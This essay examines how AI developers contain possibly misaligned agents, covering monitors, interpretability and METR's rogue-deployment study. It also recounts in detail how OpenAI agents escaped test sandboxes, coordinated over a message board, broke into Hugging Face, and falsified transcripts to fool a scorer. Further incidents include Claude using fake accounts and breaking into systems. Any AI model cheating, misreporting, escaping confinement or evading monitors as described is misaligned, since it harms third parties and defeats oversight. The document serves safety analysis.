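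Byrnes also pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite that desire. He expected future AI to learn more as brains do, changing its own weights while it works. An AI that a developer tested on Monday would then be slightly different by Tuesday. Today's language models don't change their weights as they work, but agents with saved memories already have a mild version of this problem.

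This expectation that future AI would be trained differently was one of his two main reasons for being more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose. The other was that people might not use an easy way to control AI even if they had one. Some would build an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly because they badly wanted the goal, and others would do it just to see what happened.

Later evidence supports Pope and Belrose's claim that training is a powerful tool, but also shows that developers can easily train the wrong behaviour. Training strengthens whatever earns a good mark, including cheating that the marker fails to spot. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when the task was hard enough. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples,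 compared with 7% for the previous model. A model can also learn to hide its intention to cheat, as the 2025 experiment with penalties showed, so a secret plan can survive training if it helps the model get good marks.

### Models that notice tests

Thousands of staged tests are useful only if the AI behaves in them as it would in reality. The same problem arises with people, since prisoners behave better in front of a parole board, but an AI developer can easily mistake a large number of tests for strong evidence.

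Suppose an AI misbehaves in 1% of real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it never recognises a test, it will misbehave in about ten out of 1,000. If it recognises 99% of them, the developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.9999^1,000). Running more tests of the same kind therefore helps very little compared with making them more realistic.

Models sometimes recognise tests without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found such cases when they examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

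Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved these models or the models had noticed that they were in a test.

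AI companies also publish scores on tests of how well their models follow human intentions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) warned that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She added that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

Realistic tests can deter a misaligned AI even if they never catch it. An AI that can't tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave may pass up the real one in case it is a test. Undercover police operations deter people a little in the same way, but a developer can stage false opportunities every day. Tests don't deter an AI that doesn't care about getting caught or that learns to tell them from real opportunities.

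### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model can behave well just for a test, the obvious remedy is to look inside it. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to turn these numbers into ordinary text, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. A closer reconstruction means the text must have contained more information about the numbers. The training doesn't directly reward true or readable text, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. In a set of exercises, AI agents that used the method were better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

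Developers increasingly need methods like this because models' written reasoning may be revealing less. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and that their limits are still poorly understood.

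Lindsey's team once aimed to explain completely how a model works, but has found this difficult and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Turning a model's internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this method. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that these tools can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little". Similarly, if police find a murder weapon in a suspect's house, that is strong evidence of guilt, but finding nothing is only weak evidence of innocence. A developer needs evidence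 that an AI is not misaligned before giving it more freedom.

### Turchin's layers of confinement

If no single safeguard is reliable, a developer can use many at once. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, took nuclear power stations as his model and proposed four levels of defence:

1. Design the AI so that it fails safely.
2. Limit its abilities, and shut it down at the first sign that it is working against its owners.
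3. Isolate it from the outside world.
4. Prepare ways of stopping it if it escapes.

The second level relies on a brief period when the AI is vulnerable. An AI has to think of hiding something before it can hide it, so a monitor might catch that first thought. This is less likely to work if the model can do much of its thinking without writing anything down.

Turchin counted about 30 measures that a developer could use together. He calculated that even if each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance of all of them failing would be about 4% (0.9^30). He concluded that such a combination could probably contain a human-level AI but perhaps not a superintelligence.

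The 4% figure assumes that the measures fail independently. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a single mistake that defeats all of them, such as giving an administrator's password to the wrong agent. The total chance of failure is then about 14% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.042), and adding more measures could not bring it below 10%. The accidental internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a mistake of this general kind, since the rest of the set-up relied on the network being closed.

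Turchin also assumed that people would rarely use the AI at full strength. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one. That chance falls to 37% for 10,000 uses and practically zero for 100,000. Most uses of today's models couldn't cause a catastrophe, so these odds don't apply to them directly. But developers don't ration their models as Turchin wanted. Anthropic's search included 481 million transcripts. To have a 90% chance of getting through that many uses without a catastrophe, a developer would need the risk per use to be below about 1 in 4.6 billion.

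He also warned that his system would not work against a distributed swarm, and that any containment would eventually break if millions of AIs ran for many years. His rough guess was that an AI equal to about ten people working together might be safe to contain, and one equal to more than a thousand would not be. One developer's hardware could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, so his optimism about containing a single human-level AI has little bearing on how developers would actually use one.

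### A red-teamer inside Anthropic

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Frontier Risk Report*, the first systematic study of what AI agents could get away with inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. Anthropic also let a METR researcher, David Rein, spend three weeks inside the company playing a misaligned Claude. He had to work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

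METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The motive METR had in mind was simply to finish a task. Developers train agents to do this by almost any means, and extra compute helps. In one test, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit. It reasoned that only the answers would be scored, then found a free model online and used that.

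Agents often have all the permissions of the employee who started them, and the company doesn't monitor some of the jobs they can launch. That left enough room to run about one copy of a leading model unnoticed. The weights were harder to access because Anthropic and OpenAI both required approval from two people. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta.

Rein found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and suspected there were 5 to 20 other basic ones. The company fixed one of those he found within a day. Simple tricks reliably fooled the AI monitor, but the agents were terrible at using them, even with his help.

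He still expected a misaligned Claude to get caught within days, or at most weeks, if it tried to do anything significant, because that would take many actions. If monitors had only a 2% chance of catching each action, an agent that took 200 actions would have a 98% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.98^200). Burglars who commit many burglaries get caught for the same reason. Anthropic could then find and undo most of what the agent had done.

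Surviving an investigation would have been much harder. The agent would have had to falsify its transcripts, billing records and network traffic consistently. Instead, agents disguised suspicious commands in a code that the monitors could read just as easily and that made the commands stand out. They also gave incoherent excuses. When Rein showed Anthropic's best internal models 16 good and 16 bad strategies for evading the company's monitoring, the models did little better than chance at telling the good ones from the bad.

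The agents were poor at other work that required judgement. Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it earned nothing in four attempts.

These results suggest that the agents of early 2026 were easier to contain than a dangerous employee, since METR thought competent people would have avoided many of the agents' mistakes. But a human-level AI would, by definition, make fewer of them. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

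### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic assesses how likely its own models are to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating to low.

The newer assessment rests on three claims. Anthropic considers it unlikely that models have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that one is severely misaligned across the board without Anthropic knowing. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards and other circumstances would prevent a catastrophe. The third claim deals most directly with containment, and it is noticeably weaker than the others.

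METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring seem weaker than the published evidence suggested.

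The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out any part of it, but did neither.

If the risk is low because models are not yet capable enough, it can rise with the next model even if the safeguards don't change. In November, METR described the abilities most relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Developers may therefore find it difficult to tell when a model has become capable enough to be dangerous.

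### The pressure to relax controls

An AI company earns money by giving its agents access to things, whereas a prison has no commercial reason to give its inmates more freedom. Agents that ask permission for every step are slow and annoying to use, so many people in technology companies give agents all of their own permissions and let them act without asking. Turchin expected this. He thought that a perfectly isolated AI would be useless for anything but abstract mathematics, that a full containment system would cost billions of dollars, and that competition would leave developers without the time or money to build one.

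Developers have also failed to use controls they already had. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the lapses Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and that the company said the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

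Developers don't always give in to commercial pressure. After the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down part of their training to make it safer. But most of the developer's advantages work only if somebody pays for them and uses them before an incident.

### Control of the hardware

The developer has these powers because it controls the machines, so it loses most of them when the AI runs elsewhere. The table compares copies on the developer's machines with rented copies, which still depend on the model owner's chips, and with copies run from stolen weights.

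| Power | Developer's own machines | Rented copy | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what the AI sees | Yes | Very little | No |
| Record what it reads and writes | Yes | What passes through the model | No |
| Stop it | Yes | Yes, until it switches to another model | No |
| Restore an earlier state | Yes | No | No |
| Test it in staged situations | Yes | Only on the developer's own copies | Only on the developer's own copies |
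| Retrain it | Yes | Yes, until it switches to another model | No |
| Read its internal activity | Yes | Yes, while it uses the owner's chips | No |

Even after a model is stolen, the developer can study its own copy to predict what the stolen copies will do. Police chasing a human fugitive have nothing as useful. Defenders can also restrict the supply of chips and fix the software flaws that every copy exploits.

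Whoever runs the stolen copies gains the other powers over them. A thief can pause, test and retrain the model as easily as its developer could, and can train it to help with crimes it used to refuse. If the AI escaped by itself and rents its own server, it controls its records and saved states, and no one else can retrain it.

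## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, so the company could have stopped them at any point. But it didn't realise that they were responsible until nine days after the break-in began. Two reports from August 2026 explain much of what went wrong. OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, examines the agents' messages and transcripts.

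### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and intended each one to work alone, without internet access.

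Some of the tasks probably have no solution, because their flaws give an attacker no way to reach the flag. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks remain unsolved. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

All the agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there and worked out how to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

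### What the agents were after

The agents quickly found a way to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them therefore tried to find ways to fool the scorer, and they hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

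On 10 July, an agent found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return confidential data, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers for the first time. Starting from that server, the agents gained administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

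Wijk and colleagues had an AI read the written reasoning of 100 agents and classify the reasons they gave for joining during the busiest hour. Most gave several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' work, and only 21 mentioned helping the other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for ready-made answers. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither lists escape or survival as a motive.

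This probably limited the damage, since the agents had no reason to sell the data or demand a ransom. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen access.

### How the agents organised themselves

The experiments with shared computing budgets showed that agents don't cooperate just because they run on the same model. But these agents faced a common problem, so a trick that fooled the scorer would help all of them.

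The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. According to Wijk and colleagues, this successor sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also developed rules for claiming work and for vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

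Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest, much as Shulman had predicted copies might sacrifice themselves for their group. Coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left or had already seen a forbidden answer. One recruit reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to put off its experiment for two hours, and a third agent pressed it to keep its promise. These sacrifices were small, since the agents believed they had little chance of passing anyway.

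The agents' cooperation often broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, took their silence as consent and went ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect something outside the agents' control ended the runs. Activity on the board had fallen sharply well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hundreds of agents that depend on one company's machines can all stop at once, however well they cooperate.

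### No agent told a human

In a gang of 700 people, police would have a good chance of finding an informant. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others reasoned that they had no way to contact anyone, although they didn't look for one.

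Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part. Another asked the message board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. A third agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The agents would accept limits, but they looked to each other to set them. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

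The agents also tried hard to hide their cheating, though almost always from the automated scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples were small, obvious tests, but a human investigator would be reading the same transcripts. OpenAI wrote that none of the such attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Either those logs are separate from the transcripts it gave the investigators, or the two reports contradict each other.

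### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them study the period from 26 June to 13 July, which it chose. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, which didn't include how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

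The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than their account of what the agents were thinking.

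### How long containment took

The attack in July followed two months of warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
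| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes Artifactory offline after the agents' activity crashes it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
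| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports all work with this family of models shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model and shuts it down |

Confinement failed most plainly of the five tasks of containment. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory after the July crash and blocked the flaws it knew about, but agents got out again within two days of the tests resuming. Erasing the old message board didn't help for long either, because the agents set up a new one. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made them quicker to replace the board.

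Detection failed too, although OpenAI's tools picked up some of the activity. Staff responding to an alert on 27 June worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the whole system, but those in charge of the response didn't understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI closed the route and put the same agents back in the same environment two days later.

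On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it didn't have to search for them after that.

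OpenAI was able to disable the agents, but it only began stopping the tests at 17:37 on 19 July, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind, so ending the earlier runs had not removed the danger.

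Nobody appears to have tried deterrence, and Lemieux and Abouzeid found that theories about opportunity and supervision fitted the incident better.

### Whether any weights left

OpenAI's report mentions no theft of weights, but it doesn't explicitly rule one out. The agents copied private code and data to outside services. The largest file whose size the report gives is 731 megabytes, and a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would be about 2,100 times larger. The agents also had no apparent use for weights in passing the test. A theft seems unlikely, but the agents had wide access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and the outside investigation didn't cover events after 13 July.

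After the attack, OpenAI moved the main model's weights to restricted storage and removed the other copies. In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out of their test environment and broke into another company. They did not achieve full escape, because the programs they left on Hugging Face's servers only carried out commands from models that were still running at OpenAI.

### Compared with a human hacking crew

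A crew of 700 human hackers would have been much harder to stop. Police would have had to identify them and arrest them separately at hundreds of addresses, perhaps in countries that don't extradite suspects. OpenAI could stop its agents without a warrant or the help of a foreign government.

But prosecutors could charge human hackers and turn some of them into informants. Neither works on an agent whose run ends within days, and a court could punish only OpenAI or its staff.

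During the attack, it made little difference to Hugging Face that the intruders were AI agents rather than humans. It could revoke passwords and shut them out, as it would with human hackers, but it couldn't reach the machines they were using. If the agents had been running from stolen weights on servers abroad, they would have been as hard to stop as human hackers and still impossible to prosecute.

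### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic had run the tests with an outside partner, Irregular. It told Fortune (2026) that Claude had used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords.

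Anthropic at first missed the January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because the search overlooked the set of transcripts containing it. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Claude published a malicious software package in one of the four incidents, and 15 computers installed it.

In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had left internet access on and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which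 Willison (2026) quotes. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

The incidents differed in how the agents reached the internet and in how long the organisation took to notice.

| Incident | How the agents reached the internet | Time before the organisation noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11–13 July | They broke out through Artifactory | 9 days |
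| Anthropic, three cases from April onwards | A configuration mistake left access open | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, January | A configuration mistake left access open | About 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 25–28 July | The testers allowed it | Up to 3 days |

The institute noticed soonest, after it saw unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It then ended the tests and quarantined them.

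In September, OpenAI disclosed more incidents from its wider review. These happened during more ordinary work, so turning off hacking tests would not have prevented them all. Higgins cites reports that agents collecting data from websites, including Australian and American government sites, used hacking techniques when they had trouble getting it. Agents also sent training and test data to outside services and, in 53 cases, posted images that people had uploaded. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators might consider problematic, though some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

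### A major warning or poor security

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, was surprised by what she found. She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately and were looking for the answers. She came to see the attack as a major warning, and worried it might be the last clear one. She thought it went more than half the way from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

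Cotra expects that within about six months of the August report, agents will be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. The agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gradually gain control of it, and later of governments that had come to depend on its systems. She points out that the July agents could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

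This forecast has many steps, and the July agents had taken few of them. They were trying to get a passing mark, and most of their activity ended when their runs did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had also found earlier agents poor at evading an investigation. But Cotra's point about concealment is strong, because the agents had already learned to falsify parts of their own records for a trivial purpose.

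Some security specialists see the incident as a familiar kind of failure. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) blamed bad design. OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other but let them all reach a shared service with network access. He argued that security engineers have known for decades that test environments fail, so they build in further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI had put a model trained to find security flaws into an environment that wasn't built to hold hostile code.

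If Horatau is right, the incident does not weaken the parity argument much. A skilled human hacker in the same environment might also have got out, and better precautions could have contained both. The weak passwords and open connections in Anthropic's cases support this view. However, the OpenAI agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and then gained administrator access at a second company that had its own defences, and many hospitals and councils are less well defended than Hugging Face.

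OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and said that organisations should expect criminals to use such groups. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, OpenAI also helped to gather support from more than 100 companies for an open letter about AI-powered cyberattacks. But most of the changes to its own systems are standard security measures. Risky code now has to run in separate virtual machines behind two layers of network controls. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

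Tests in this rebuilt environment will help show which reading is closer to the truth. Horatau's explanation, poor design, will look largely sufficient if agents as capable as those of July can't escape, but insufficient if they can.
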